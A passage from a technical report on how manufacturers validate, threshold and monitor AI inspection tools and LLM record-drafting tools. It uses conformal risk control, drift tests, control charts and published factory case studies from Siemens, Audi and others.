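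The 33 automatic decisions contained no errors, but that is too little evidence for a plant to responsibly let a tool work alone. The zero-error formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/33), gives a 95% upper limit of 8.7% on the error rate, and the rule of three gives 9.1%. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya report a 95% interval for accuracy of 89.4% to 100%, which allows an error rate of up to 10.6%. Their limit is higher because the interval is two-sided.

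The scores were also much too low. If they had been calibrated, the tool would have been wrong on about 45 of the 223 images in the middle group, but it made no errors there. A threshold of 0.60 would have let the tool decide 256 of the 270 images without an error, with an upper limit of 1.2% on the error rate. But this threshold would be chosen from the test results, so it would need to be tested on new images.

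Only one of the two errors would have changed what happened to the part. The system accepts parts with scratches and sends those with inclusions or pitted surfaces for rework. It mistook a scratch for an inclusion, which would have caused unnecessary rework. It also mistook an inclusion for a pitted surface, but both defects lead to rework. Every image in the set shows a defect, and "accept" means only that the defect is tolerable, so the study can't measure how often the tool would pass a defective part as flawless or flag a flawless one.

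### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. It works with any model, and the plant doesn't need to know how the scores are distributed. The plant first chooses a loss to limit and the highest average loss, α, that it will tolerate. The loss must never increase as the threshold gets stricter. The share of defective parts that the tool accepts without review meets this condition.

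The plant then takes three steps:

1. It collects n defective parts that had no part in training and records the tool's confidence that each one is good.
2. For each possible threshold, it counts how many of the n parts the tool would accept without review. Call this number k.
3. It chooses the least strict threshold at which (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the tool gets the next defective part wrong. Here are invented results for 300 defective parts and a target of 1%.

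| Confidence needed to accept | Defective parts accepted, out of 300 | (k + 1) / 301 | Good parts accepted without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 14 | 5.0% | 97% |
| 0.90 | 6 | 2.3% | 93% |
| 0.95 | 2 | 1.0% | 85% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.3% | 60% |

The plant would choose 0.95. The tool would then accept without review, on average, no more than one defective part every two days, and people would check about 1,500 good parts a day and nearly all the defective ones. With fewer than 99 defective parts to calibrate on, no threshold can meet a 1% target, so the method sends every part to people.

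*Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) applies the same idea to images of industrial surfaces. The user sets the share of defects the system may miss.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a plant might have collected. A plant that sets its threshold this way with 300 parts has about a 42% chance of a true miss rate above 1%. This can happen if those parts happen to be easier than usual. A related method called Learn-then-Test keeps the risk below the target with a chosen probability, such as 90%, but lowers coverage. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) uses it to limit the error rate among automatically approved fields in financial documents, separately for each type of field. The same approach might suit batch records, where a wrong weight and a wrong date have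 different consequences.

The 1% target is also an average over all defects. Suppose ten of the 300 calibration parts had cracks, and the only two parts the tool accepted were cracked. The plant would meet its target even though the tool missed a fifth of the cracks. Calibrating on cracks alone would not help, because with ten parts the lowest target the method can meet is 1/11, or 9%. Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026), two of whom work at the tyre maker Michelin, propose a compromise in *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*. Their method gives rare groups more weight and controls the average across groups, so common defects can't outweigh rare ones. It was very conservative in their tests on two public image sets. Because it still controls an average, one group can exceed the limit if the others stay well below it.

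The guarantee also does not cover decisions by the people who handle the remaining cases, who may pass defective parts that the tool flagged. A second check before anyone clears a flagged part is therefore worthwhile. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of conformal risk control in fraud detection, saying that it does not model the review work and, in its basic form, assumes a fixed calibration set.

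Selective risk needs a different method because it can rise as the threshold gets stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their guarantee can then fail badly. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) repairs the guarantee by tightening the target according to how much the result would change if one calibration case were left out. In a test with 1,000 calibration photographs from the public ImageNet set and a target accuracy of 90%, the original method ended up just below the target and the corrected one just above. The correction was only 0.6 percentage points, but a good production line has far fewer errors to learn from than ImageNet's everyday photographs.

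The most important assumption is that future cases resemble past ones. Formally, the calibration cases and the next case must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their probabilities. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the same condition. A new supplier breaks this condition, and so do seeded defects that are easier to see than natural ones.

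Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens as new cases diverge from the calibration set. They also offer a correction for known differences. If a plant starts making twice as much of one product, it can give that product's calibration parts more weight. But reweighting can't correct for a type of defect or a lighting condition missing from the calibration set.

### How much drift lowers accuracy

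Recent tests suggest that some changes barely affect a tool's performance, while others make the tool useless. Most of these tests report AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defective image a higher defect score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) tested five inspection methods on images before and after adding noise, blur, colour changes and shifts in perspective. The methods scored between 87.9% and 91.6% on the original images, but only between 48.6% and 74.4% on the altered ones. The method that fell furthest, from 90.7% to 48.6%, had been less than a percentage point behind the best one, so a good score on clean images is weak evidence of robustness.

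In the same study, scores fell by only 1.6 to 11.5 points on another image set, for which photographers had physically changed the background, lighting and camera angle. The artificial changes may have been harsher than those in a normal factory. A plant can check this during the parallel stage by dimming a lamp or moving the camera a few millimetres.

Weatherly and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, simulated gradual drift in images of one product, magnetic tiles. They altered the images in ten increasingly strong steps and let each method learn from every step. One series changed the colours, one added blur, and one rotated and warped the tiles as a misaligned camera would. Under rotation and warping, every method did no better than guessing, including their own, which did best in all their other tests. Specialised methods for learning under drift did not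 consistently beat simply retraining on a mix of old and new images. For a camera that can shift, a rigid mount is probably a better investment than an adaptive model.

The steel network in RobustDefect-LLM was also fragile. Mild blur, noise and brightness changes reduced its accuracy from 99.3% to 87.8%, and two stronger levels reduced it to 38.5% and 33.7%. The confidence analysis used the clean images, so it doesn't show whether the confidence threshold would have sent these errors to people.

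Even an excellent test result depends on the test conditions. The system in *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) caught all 104 defective components in its test, and rules based on the factory's own acceptance criteria cut false rejects from 159 to 30 out of about 276 good components. According to the paper, maintaining this performance requires stable optics and adaptation to new forms of defect. Even under the original conditions, the true miss rate could be as high as about 2.9%, the 95% confidence limit given by the rule of three for 104 defects with no misses.

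### Monitoring without routine review

Once people stop reviewing the tool's decisions, a plant has four main sources of evidence that something has gone wrong, and some are much faster than others.

The fastest check is whether the tool's inputs still resemble those in its tests. Software compares recent images with a reference set and raises an alarm if their brightness, sharpness or other features have shifted. This check needs no reference decisions. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tried several such checks on satellite images. Detection generally improved as the checks compared more images. One check worked well even on the smallest groups, while others needed many more images. The same check could also behave differently with another model or another kind of shift. On the hypothetical line, 500 parts take about 72 minutes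 if it runs day and night, so a check that needs that many could still reveal a failed lamp within two hours.

It is hard to decide how large a shift should raise an alarm. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) describes fixed limits as unworkable for industrial data, which fluctuate even when nothing is wrong, and proposes limits that adapt to the normal amount of variation. However, an adaptive limit may adjust to slow deterioration, such as a fading lamp, and fail to raise an alarm. A plant can guard against this by also comparing each week's images with the original test images. Neither comparison can detect a change that does not alter the images, such as a customer's decision to stop tolerating a certain scratch.

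The second source is a control chart of the reject rate. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) treats a sudden change in how often a model flags carpet as a reason to investigate, since yarn lots, dye batches and patterns all change what is normal. The tool on the hypothetical line rejects about 145 parts a day, with a standard deviation of about 12. A conventional chart raises an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means below 109 or above 180. If the tool stopped recognising defects, it would reject only the 100 or so good parts it wrongly flags each day, and the chart would raise an alarm on the first day about four times in five. But if the tool began to miss ten defects a day instead of five, the average would fall only to about 140, and the chart would take around eight months to raise an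 alarm.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at finding small changes. Each day the plant adds the shortfall below the usual 145 rejects to a running total, subtracts an allowance of 2.5, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. If the plant investigates when the total reaches about 90, it will detect the doubled miss rate in about a month on average, with a false alarm roughly every 400 days. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of drift detection in computer models of physical systems, lists CUSUM among the methods that track a model's errors and warns that these methods may react late because errors increase only after conditions have changed. On a chart of rejects, an increase in defects can also hide an increase in misses.

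Seeded defects measure the miss rate directly. If the plant sends ten a day past the camera, it will see on the first day whether the tool has failed completely. It needs about 80 seeded defects, or eight days, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from the usual 10% to 20%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The tool inspects the seeded defects without a reviewer, so most of the work is making them and getting them back.

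Later evidence comes from downstream tests, assembly problems and complaints. In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, a position paper based partly on workshops with manufacturers, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) note that quality problems often emerge late in production or afterwards. A leak test two days downstream may reveal missed cracks fairly quickly, but complaints take much longer. If customers report defects after three months on average, a plant whose tool has started to miss five more defective parts a day will have shipped about 450 extra by then.

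| Evidence | If the tool stops recognising defects | If it misses 10 a day instead of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | Hours, but only if the images change | Hours, but only if the images change |
| Daily reject-rate chart | Usually the first day | About 8 months |
| CUSUM chart | About 3 days | About a month |
| Ten seeded defects a day | First day | About 8 days |
| Complaints | About 3 months | More than 3 months |

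These times depend on the line's high volume. Suppose a tool grades 40 deviations a month and normally grades a tenth of them as serious. If it stopped grading any as serious, the first clear sign would be a month with no serious grades, which would happen only 1.5% of the time if the tool were working normally.

Complaints are still worth tracking because they can reveal a type of defect that nobody thought to seed. Checking a small random sample of the tool's confident decisions can reveal such defects sooner. Oppermann and colleagues also keep spot checks in a process that runs mostly by itself.

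### Changes that call for a new test

A plant can act on a known change without waiting for an alarm. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) calls for formal change control whenever a company retrains a model, updates its algorithm or uses it in a new setting. The company should record the reason for the change, assess its impact, validate it and obtain approval before introducing it. The paper also recommends periodic evaluations, which may lead the company to recalibrate, retrain or retire the tool.

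They don't specify how much human checking each change requires. A reasonable scheme would base the amount on which part of the earlier evidence no longer applies.

| Change | New test | Stage in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, including a retrained one | Unseen images with reference decisions | Parallel, beside the old version |
| New camera, lens or lamp | The same good and defective parts under the old and new equipment | Full review |
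| New supplier or material | Seeded defects in the new material, and false rejects on the first lots | Full review of those lots |
| New product | A complete comparison with inspectors | Parallel, for that product only |
| New threshold or decision rule | Fresh cases that did not influence the choice | Sampled review |
| New definition of a defect | New reference decisions, then a new threshold | Full review |

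Software changes are the easiest to test because a plant can run the new version on stored images, as long as the developers didn't train it on them. The plant can then run it beside the old version to see how the two differ on current production. The digital-twin review describes the same arrangement, with the updated model taking over only after validation. Stored images can't test a new camera, so the plant also needs to keep the physical parts.

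Decision rules need the same control as models. In the multi-view study, the rules removed 129 false rejects without any change to the model. A careless rule could just as easily have let defective components through.

A new supplier is the easiest change to overlook, because the purchasing department may not know that a slightly shinier material can affect camera inspection. The plant can require purchasing to notify the quality unit of supplier changes and set the input check to send unfamiliar parts to people until someone has investigated.

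Frequent retraining makes autonomy harder to justify. Weatherly and Lin's method can adapt to a new task in under 30 seconds, but the test that follows takes just as long. If a critical defect turns up once a day and the plant retrains every month, each version will inspect only about 30 such defects before the next one replaces it. Even if a version catches them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Such a plant would have to retrain less often, seed many more defects or keep people on that inspection.

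## Results reported from factories

Factories that publish results from AI inspection usually report how much checking they saved, but seldom how many defects the tool missed. Most of the detailed accounts come from electronics and car plants, and the company reporting the result often built or sold the tool.

### False calls at Rastatt and Erlangen

*Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) describes how most electronics plants check soldered circuit boards. A camera system measures every joint and compares the measurements with fixed limits. Boards within the limits move on, and an operator examines the rest by eye. Many of the flagged boards turn out to be good, so some plants now use an AI tool to identify these false calls, and the boards it clears skip the operator. If the tool clears a defective board, the error is a false accept, which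 electronics makers call a slip.

Siemens has such a tool at its plant in Rastatt, Germany, which makes heating and ventilation controls. According to Siemens' *Using AOI false call reduction software increases first pass yield*, only 60% of boards used to pass the camera without a manual check, and 97.5% of the alarms were false. The tool raised this first-pass yield by 42%. This must be a relative increase, to about 85%, because adding 42 percentage points to 60% would exceed 100%. If the tool missed no defects, the figures for 10,000 boards would be as follows.

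| Per 10,000 boards | Before | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a manual check | 6,000 | 8,520 |
| Sent to an operator | 4,000 | 1,480 |
| Good boards among those sent | 3,900 | 1,380 |
| Defective boards among those sent | 100 | 100 |

Operators would then check 63% fewer boards. But first-pass yield would be the same even if the 2,520 boards the tool cleared included all 100 defective ones, because it counts every board that skips the operator, good or bad. It therefore doesn't measure whether the tool is safe.

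The higher yield implies that the tool decides alone on the boards it clears, while people still check the others. Siemens does not give a slip rate, but says that it addresses concerns about slips in an assessment before installation and that the tool is consistently more accurate than the operator. The accuracy claim is hard to check because the tool learned partly from operators' decisions. Rastatt's head of process and technology says that operators tired of false alarms become more likely to approve faulty boards, so some of the training labels are probably wrong. A model can average out operators' random lapses, but it will copy their consistent mistakes. The plant would need reference decisions from a better method, such as an electrical test, to tell the two kinds of error apart.

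Pfab and Rothering, both of Siemens, set targets for such tools of at least 40% fewer false calls and at most 1% slips. Rastatt's figures comfortably meet the first target. Showing that the tool meets the second would take about 300 defective boards without a slip, or about 30,000 boards in total if one in 100 is defective. The installation took about 24 weeks from the first discussions to normal operation, and Siemens reports that it paid for itself in eight months.

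The Siemens plant in Erlangen makes boards for motor drives and machine tools, and uses cameras to check that every component is in place before soldering. *Siemens Electronics Factory Erlangen Reduces Machine Learning Deployment Time by 80%* (2024), published by AWS, which supplies the plant's cloud computing, reports that the false-call rate fell by more than half, but doesn't give the starting rate. Halving the rate would save 1,950 checks per 10,000 boards if it started at 39%, as at Rastatt, but only 100 if it started at 2%.

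The term "false-call rate" is also ambiguous. In the Rastatt example, false calls fall by 65%, but the share of alarms that are false falls only from 97.5% to 93.2%, so a company can report whichever figure sounds better. Another sentence on the AWS page has the share of assembly errors the plant prevents falling from around 60% to around 4%, which seems to be backwards.

Retraining a model at Erlangen now takes about five minutes instead of 30, and storage costs have fallen by more than 90%. AWS gives no details of how the plant tests each new version.

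In the trade magazine Circuits Assembly, a Siemens manager describes a different AI project at Erlangen, which traces the causes of defects. In a proof of concept, the plant got below 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The software doesn't inspect boards or replace inspectors, and Siemens had not yet put it into daily use. Projects like this make before-and-after figures for an inspection tool harder to interpret. If soldering improves during the same period, fewer joints will be close to the limits, and false calls will fall even if the tool has no effect.

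### Why plants often start with false rejects

A tool that re-examines only rejected parts can do no more than limited damage. At Rastatt, the camera passes 6,000 of every 10,000 boards, and the tool has no effect on those. At worst, it would clear every board the camera rejects, releasing 100 defective ones. A tool that also replaced the camera could release boards with defects that the camera now catches easily.

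The plant also has the data it needs. Operators have judged every flagged board, so each one has a label, while nobody has looked at most of the accepted boards. The work saved is easy to count, because every cleared false call is a check that somebody no longer makes. If the tool is too cautious, the plant loses little, since, as Pfab and Rothering point out, a false call the tool fails to remove leaves things as they were.

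Rastatt's specialists had tried adjusting the camera's settings, with limited success. A model can do better than looser limits because it considers many measurements together. A joint slightly too far to the left may be harmless if everything else about it is normal, but a fixed limit rejects it anyway.

Slips remain just as serious. Before the tool arrived, every correct alarm led to a human check, so each slip is a defect that the plant had already detected and then let through. The tool also can't find defects the camera missed, so automating the handling of false rejects doesn't reduce existing false accepts.

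### Skipping the X-ray test at Amberg

Siemens' plant in Amberg X-rayed every board to check solder joints hidden under connectors. The test was slow, took place in batches away from the production line, and limited the line's output. Another X-ray machine would cost about €500,000, according to Siemens' *Digital transformation*. As an alternative, the company trained a model on data from the production process to predict whether a board's joints were sound, so that boards predicted to be sound would not need the X-ray test.

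This gives the tool a larger role than at Rastatt, because its output determines which boards are tested. Siemens says the model is running at the plant, but doesn't say how many boards skip the test, how many defects get through as a result, or whether Siemens avoided buying the machine.

Amberg was also a pilot site in QU4LITY, an EU research project on reducing defects. *Pilot*, an entry in the database of EFFRA, a European manufacturing research association, lists a 20% improvement in the false-positive rate but marks the actual rate as confidential. The project's public summary on CORDIS, *Digital Reality in Zero Defect Manufacturing*, covers the period to July 2022 and gives no result for Amberg. Neither source shows that the pilot reduced X-ray testing, though it may have worked well.

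The most detailed published figures from Amberg are for another tool. Schmidt, Thielen and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced X-Ray Inspection of Solder Joints in SMT Electronics Production*, trained a neural network to re-examine X-ray images of components the X-ray machine had flagged. This could spare operators some work, but it would not relieve the bottleneck, because every board must still go through the machine first.

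In Schmidt and colleagues' main test, the network judged 642 of 647 joints correctly, or 99.2%. All five mistakes were defective joints classified as good, so it missed 5.7% of the 88 defective joints. Moving the threshold eliminated the misses but made the network reject about 5% of the good joints. However, the researchers found this threshold on the same images they used for the test, and even a fair test with no misses among 88 defects would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3.4%. They concluded that the network needed to be more accurate before the plant could integrate it reliably.

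If a board skips the X-ray, the plant can't tell whether the model's prediction was right, so it would have to keep X-raying a random sample of the boards that would otherwise skip it. The best time to test the model is during a parallel stage, while every board is still X-rayed.

Collecting 300 defective joints for such a test would take at least three million joints, because more than 99.99% of them are good. With up to 79 joints on each side of a board, that is about 38,000 sides. This is a lot for most factories, but the Amberg plant makes about 17 million products a year.

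### Welds, spatter and labels at Audi

At Audi's plant in Neckarsulm, AI appears to have extended inspection instead of reducing it. The body of an Audi A6 has about 5,300 spot welds, and staff used to check a random selection with ultrasound. Audi announced in December 2021 that it was piloting a model to detect abnormal welds. By June 2023, Audi was using it on about 1.5 million welds on 300 cars per shift, and staff could concentrate on the welds it flagged. Kühne (2026) reports in the slide deck *AI @ Audi* that AI now inspects all welding points, using process and equipment data.

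It is unclear how much more the plant now checks. Audi compares the 1.5 million welds with "around 5,000 spot welds per vehicle" under the ultrasound method, but 1.5 million welds across 300 vehicles is also 5,000 per vehicle. The older figure is probably the total number of welds on a car, of which staff tested only some, since random checks would not normally cover every weld.

Audi gives no rate for missed bad welds or false alarms. At this volume, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 1,500 good welds flagged per shift. Missing a bad weld matters less here than on a line where people used to check every weld, since most of these welds previously went untested. It is still important to know whether staff test some welds at random, because ultrasound checks on flagged welds alone can't show what the model misses. A random sample would also make the model easier to roll out, because Audi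 has to retrain it for plants with different weld settings and should test each version separately.

A second system at Neckarsulm detects weld spatter, drops of metal that can injure workers or damage cables. Siemens, which supplied the computing equipment, says workers used to search for the drops by hand, with 60 seconds per car and 1,000 cars a day. At first, the AI marked each drop with light so that a worker could grind it off. In January 2026, Audi reported that a robot arm had taken over the grinding, so the AI's output now leads directly to an action. Grinding a clean spot by mistake probably does little harm, but nobody has published how often the system overlooks a drop.

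A third system, IRIS, comes closest to the sampled-review stage. It uses cameras to check that each car has the right labels, in the right place and language. According to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Audi makes a quantum leap in AI for quality*, IRIS saves about a minute per car, and employees still make spot checks. IRIS has also qualified as an inspection tool under the German car industry's guidance on image processing.

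Labels are a good place to begin sampled review. The plant knows which label each car should have, so a person can resolve a doubtful case in seconds. Staff can also test the system easily by attaching a few wrong labels. Audi has not published the sampling fraction or the number of errors the spot checks find.

### Silverline and Catalyx

Two other tools officially leave the decision to people. One is the inspection cell for cooker hoods at the Silverline factory in Turkey, where the time for a quality check fell from 82 to 61 seconds and the number of operators at the station fell from three to one. If all three had worked for the full 82 seconds, labour per hood would have fallen by 75%, from 246 operator-seconds to 61. Not all of this reduction would be due to the AI, because the cell also automated other tests, such as electrical safety.

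Ünal and colleagues, whose company developed the cell, accepted the detector's accuracy of about 85% because an operator checks every area it flags. This check catches false alarms but not missed defects, which the paper doesn't report separately. The arrangement resembles full review, but operators now look at the hoods far less, so much of the surface probably gets little human attention.

Operators found the work less mentally demanding with the cell, a statistically significant difference. But their average score for readiness to use technology was lower with the cell (2.88) than with manual inspection (3.18). In interviews, several said they felt less engaged, and they were cautious about leaving quality decisions to the AI. Their caution is reasonable given the detector's accuracy, and it may be useful because an operator who doubts the tool is more likely to look beyond the areas it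 flags.

The other tool is for medical and pharmaceutical production. Before a line switches to a new product, staff must make sure no parts, labels or documents remain from the last one, because a leftover label could end up on the wrong product. Catalyx (2026) sells a system that photographs the same high-risk places at every changeover, compares the pictures with a properly cleared line and flags any differences. Operators review whatever it flags and make the final decision. In November 2026, the company announced that it had validated the system under GMP conditions at Viant, a contract manufacturer.

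Validation shows that a system meets its written requirements and suits its intended use, but not necessarily that operators find more forgotten items with it than without it. The announcement contains no detection rates. Catalyx cites its own survey, in which 70% of organisations had at least one failed line clearance in a year, but that figure doesn't measure how well the system works.

Viant's chief operating officer calls the system "a reliable second set of eyes", which suggests that operators still inspect the line themselves. If so, the system could make inspection worse only if operators came to rely on it and stopped checking areas outside the cameras' view. A plant could test for this cheaply by hiding a few old labels on a cleared line, counting how many the operators and the system find, and removing any that remain before production restarts.

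### What company figures leave out

None of these companies gives a miss rate for a tool in regular production. One likely reason is that they don't know it, since measuring it requires seeded defects or random checks of accepted parts.

Companies also have little reason to publish a miss rate, even if they know it. Customers could read a rate of 1% as an admission that the company ships defective products, even though it may be better than any human inspector could manage. The accounts of Rastatt, Erlangen and Viant are also partly advertisements, which gives the companies more reason to report labour savings than confidence intervals.

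Selective reporting probably makes the savings look larger than most plants should expect. Suppose 20 plants install the same tool, and it reduces manual checks by 20% on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between plants. The largest reduction among the 20 would typically be about 48%. If the supplier wrote a case study about only that plant, the reported reduction could be accurate and still be more than twice what the next customer is likely to get.

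A plant is more likely to buy a tool after an unusually bad period, so some of the improvement may have happened anyway. The plants in these accounts are also unusual. Siemens and Audi have their own AI specialists and detailed production data, and the Siemens plants can get help from the software's developers. A small supplier with older cameras may not achieve the same results.

Peer review doesn't remove these problems. Pfab and Rothering examined four papers on AI inspection of circuit boards and found no published data or code for any of them. Three did not define success criteria in advance. The fourth had a target of zero slips, but its threshold seems to have been chosen after the test results were known. None analysed whether conditions had changed over time. In Pfab and Rothering's own data, groups of similar measurements appeared only during certain periods. If researchers split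 such data at random, the model trains on examples from the same periods as the test data, so the results are weak evidence of how it will perform on next month's boards. Pfab and Rothering therefore kept the later half of their data for testing, to imitate real use.

The published savings still have some value as evidence, because plants can count manual checks fairly reliably and staff at Rastatt would soon have noticed if the tool cleared no false calls. The cases make it plausible that AI can remove a large share of false rejects under good conditions. They provide almost no evidence that it does so without letting more defects through, so a plant considering a similar tool has to test that on its own parts. The most useful figure to request from a supplier presenting a case study is the number of confirmed defects in a random sample of the parts the tool cleared.

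## AI that reviews and drafts quality records

Drug manufacturers also use AI on the records that accompany a product. A tool can check a completed batch record for missing entries, copy test results from a supplier's certificate into a database, grade a deviation, or draft an investigation report. In PharmTech's *Manufacturing Intelligence Episode 1* (2026), Rick Jaenisch of Open Biopharma says the industry's most significant use of generative AI is for deviations.

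Most of the newer tools use a large language model. The software turns scanned pages into text, finds the passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model, which writes an answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), those passages come from the company's documents, such as procedures and past deviations. An error at any step can reach the answer. In a finished report, a misread handwritten 7 looks the same as a number the model made up.

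AI could save many hours of record review. *From Paper to Structured JSON* (Agarwal, Bendre and Rojkova, 2026) puts the review of one batch record at about three hours. At that rate, a plant that makes 100 batches a month would spend about 300 hours a month on review, roughly the full-time work of two people.

### Why written outputs are harder to score

Written records are harder to compare than judgments about whether a ring is scratched, because two investigators can describe the same event in different words and both be right. A word-by-word comparison would count harmless rephrasing as error but give an almost perfect score to a draft that dropped the "not" from "did not exceed the limit".

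In *Can Foundational Large Language Models Assist with Conducting Pharmaceuticals Manufacturing Investigations?*, Salami, Smith-Goettler and Yadav (2024), who worked at the drug maker Merck & Co., had three language models extract five details from each of 20 real deviation reports. They scored each answer as accurate, acceptable or inaccurate, and "acceptable" covered answers that missed minor details or had no single correct version. In several cases, the two better models gave a major contributing factor as the root cause. Salami and colleagues scored these answers as acceptable because better instructions could mostly fix them. That seems too lenient for a plant deciding whether to rely on a tool, since a corrective action aimed at the wrong cause may not stop the problem from recurring.

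One wrong answer in the same study was very plausible. A report didn't include the location of the deviation, but it mentioned a contract manufacturer in a certain state. The model named a site in that state that the drug company owned. The three models are now old, but a reviewer today could easily approve an answer like that, because the site exists and makes the company's products.

Omissions are harder still to notice, because a reviewer reading a fluent report sees only what is in it. Agarwal and colleagues, who work for the software vendor MasterControl, measured omissions when they converted three batch records into structured data. On their example record, 88.7% of the original words reached the output, and 79.0% of the fields were accurate. The record still scored 89.1% overall, labelled "excellent", because the system scored 100% on measures such as keeping the steps in order. The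 other two records scored lower. Word coverage also doesn't show what is missing, and losing a temperature limit may reduce it less than losing a page footer.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, asked 14 commercial model services whether public documents on blood glucose meters met particular FDA recommendations. Each service received the same 70 requests five times a day on two days, with settings chosen to minimize variation where the service accepted them. Twelve of the 14 services changed their verdict on at least one request. Five identical requests to Claude Opus 5.5 on the same day produced one "satisfied", one "not satisfied" and three "cannot determine". Through one service, this model changed its verdict on 11 of the 70 requests and the passages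 it cited on 23, so the cited evidence can change even when the verdict does not.

Suzuki also got identical results on every run by using an open model on dedicated hardware with special software. Moving the system to another type of graphics processor changed 34 of 776 verdicts. Suzuki didn't measure whether the verdicts were right, and nobody outside Suzuki's company has reproduced the work. Identical outputs would make a tool easier to audit, but it could still repeat the same mistake. Identical outputs alone would not lift the draft EU annex's ban on generative AI in critical uses.

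### Scoring a draft in small pieces

A plant can compare written outputs in the parallel stage if it breaks them into items that someone can check. Before anyone sees a draft, an expert reads the source records and lists what a complete report must contain. Scorers then mark any listed item missing from the draft as an omission. They also split the draft into separate claims and look for each one in the source.

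In an invented example, an operator mixing a batch of eye drops left to answer an alarm, and the mixer ran for 40 minutes instead of 30. A chart recorder showed that the solution reached 27 °C, above its limit of 25 °C.

| Required item | Source records | Tool's draft | Score | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 118 | 118 | Correct | – |
| Mixing time | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | Correct | – |
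| Time limit | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | Correct | – |
| Temperature | 27 °C, limit 25 °C | Not mentioned | Omitted | Serious |
| Cause | Not yet established | "Operator error" | Unsupported | Serious |
| Similar past case | Deviation 412 | Deviation 412 | Correct | – |
| Grade | Major | Minor | Wrong | Serious |

Four of the draft's six claims are correct (67%), and the draft gets four of the seven required items right (57%). Neither percentage is a good basis for accepting the tool. If the form had 20 more routine fields and the tool filled them all in correctly, the second score would rise to 24 out of 27 (89%), but the plant would still have recorded an overheated batch as a minor operator error. The plant therefore needs a separate limit for serious errors, those that could change the grade, the batch decision or the corrective action.

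Two experts should score each draft independently, without knowing whether a person or the tool wrote it. They have to score reports by the plant's own staff in the same way, so that there is something to compare the tool with. Both kinds of report should use the same template, since polished prose may already reveal which ones the tool wrote. The experts can decide in advance which grades are defensible. If they would accept either "minor" or "major" for a borderline event, the tool shouldn't lose points for choosing either. The plant should also report how often the two experts agreed, because small differences between the tool and the staff mean little if the experts often disagree.

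Each record should go through the tool several times, on more than one day. In Suzuki's tests, one model gave the same verdict on each record in all five runs within a day, but changed one or two verdicts between days. Five identical answers about a single record are weak evidence of consistency, because the chance of a different answer on any given run could still be as high as 45%. It is better to repeat runs over many records and report both the average rate of serious errors and the share of records with a serious error in at least one run. The first figure shows what to expect in use, when the tool will normally run once per record. The second shows for how many records a correct result depends on chance.

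Running the tool twice and sending disagreements to a person is also a useful safeguard. If the tool gets a certain deviation wrong in one run out of five, two runs will disagree about it 32% of the time. But if it always makes the same mistake, like the tool at the packaging site that never graded anything above medium, the two runs will agree.

Serious deviations are rare, which limits any such test. If a plant handles 40 deviations a month and a tenth are serious, collecting 300 serious ones takes more than six years. Using old deviations can shorten the wait, but a RAG tool may find the finished report, including the grade, in its document store, so the plant has to remove the test cases from the store first. Drapeau (2026) adds in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that a company can't prove its test cases were absent from the data used to train an outside supplier's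 model. The risk is probably small for unpublished internal reports, unless the supplier trained the model on its customers' documents.

### One deviation through the four stages

In the parallel stage, a reviewer grades the eye-drop deviation as major without seeing the tool's draft, which gives a different grade. The experts look into the disagreement and find that the tool never received the temperature chart, which the plant keeps in a separate system, so a better model would not have helped. The plant connects the chart, treats the result as a new version of the tool and restarts the test.

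In the full-review stage, the reviewer first uses the source records to grade the deviation, then opens the draft, where each claim links to the passage that supports it. The reviewer accepts or changes every item, including a required temperature entry. The plant occasionally inserts a deliberate error, for example by changing 27 °C to 24 °C, deleting the temperature or citing a nonexistent past deviation. It corrects the error before the report becomes final. Drapeau recommends testing reviewers under realistic time pressure on specific failures, such as invented references and unsupported causes. A course on the risks of AI would not show whether reviewers can find these errors.

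Sampled review saves almost no work on the grades, because at 40 deviations a month Dodge's rule for the sampling fraction requires checking 90% of them. If each report has 20 copied facts, the plant produces 800 a month, and the same rule requires checking only about 5% of them, or one per report. The rule assumes that errors are independent, so it is less reliable when one misread page spoils ten fields, but checking one field from every report limits the effect. A person would still read every grade and every stated cause.

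In the autonomous stage, the tool could send the report to the mixing team and code it for trend analysis without anyone checking. A misaddressed report is delayed by a day, and the recipient notices the mistake. Letting the tool close minor deviations by itself would be a much bigger step, because it would then close the report drafted in the table as a minor case of operator error, and nobody would look at the temperature.

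### Trials and company accounts

The review *Large language models in healthcare quality management* finds that the evidence for pharmaceutical quality work comes mainly from industry reports, with few peer-reviewed validation studies.

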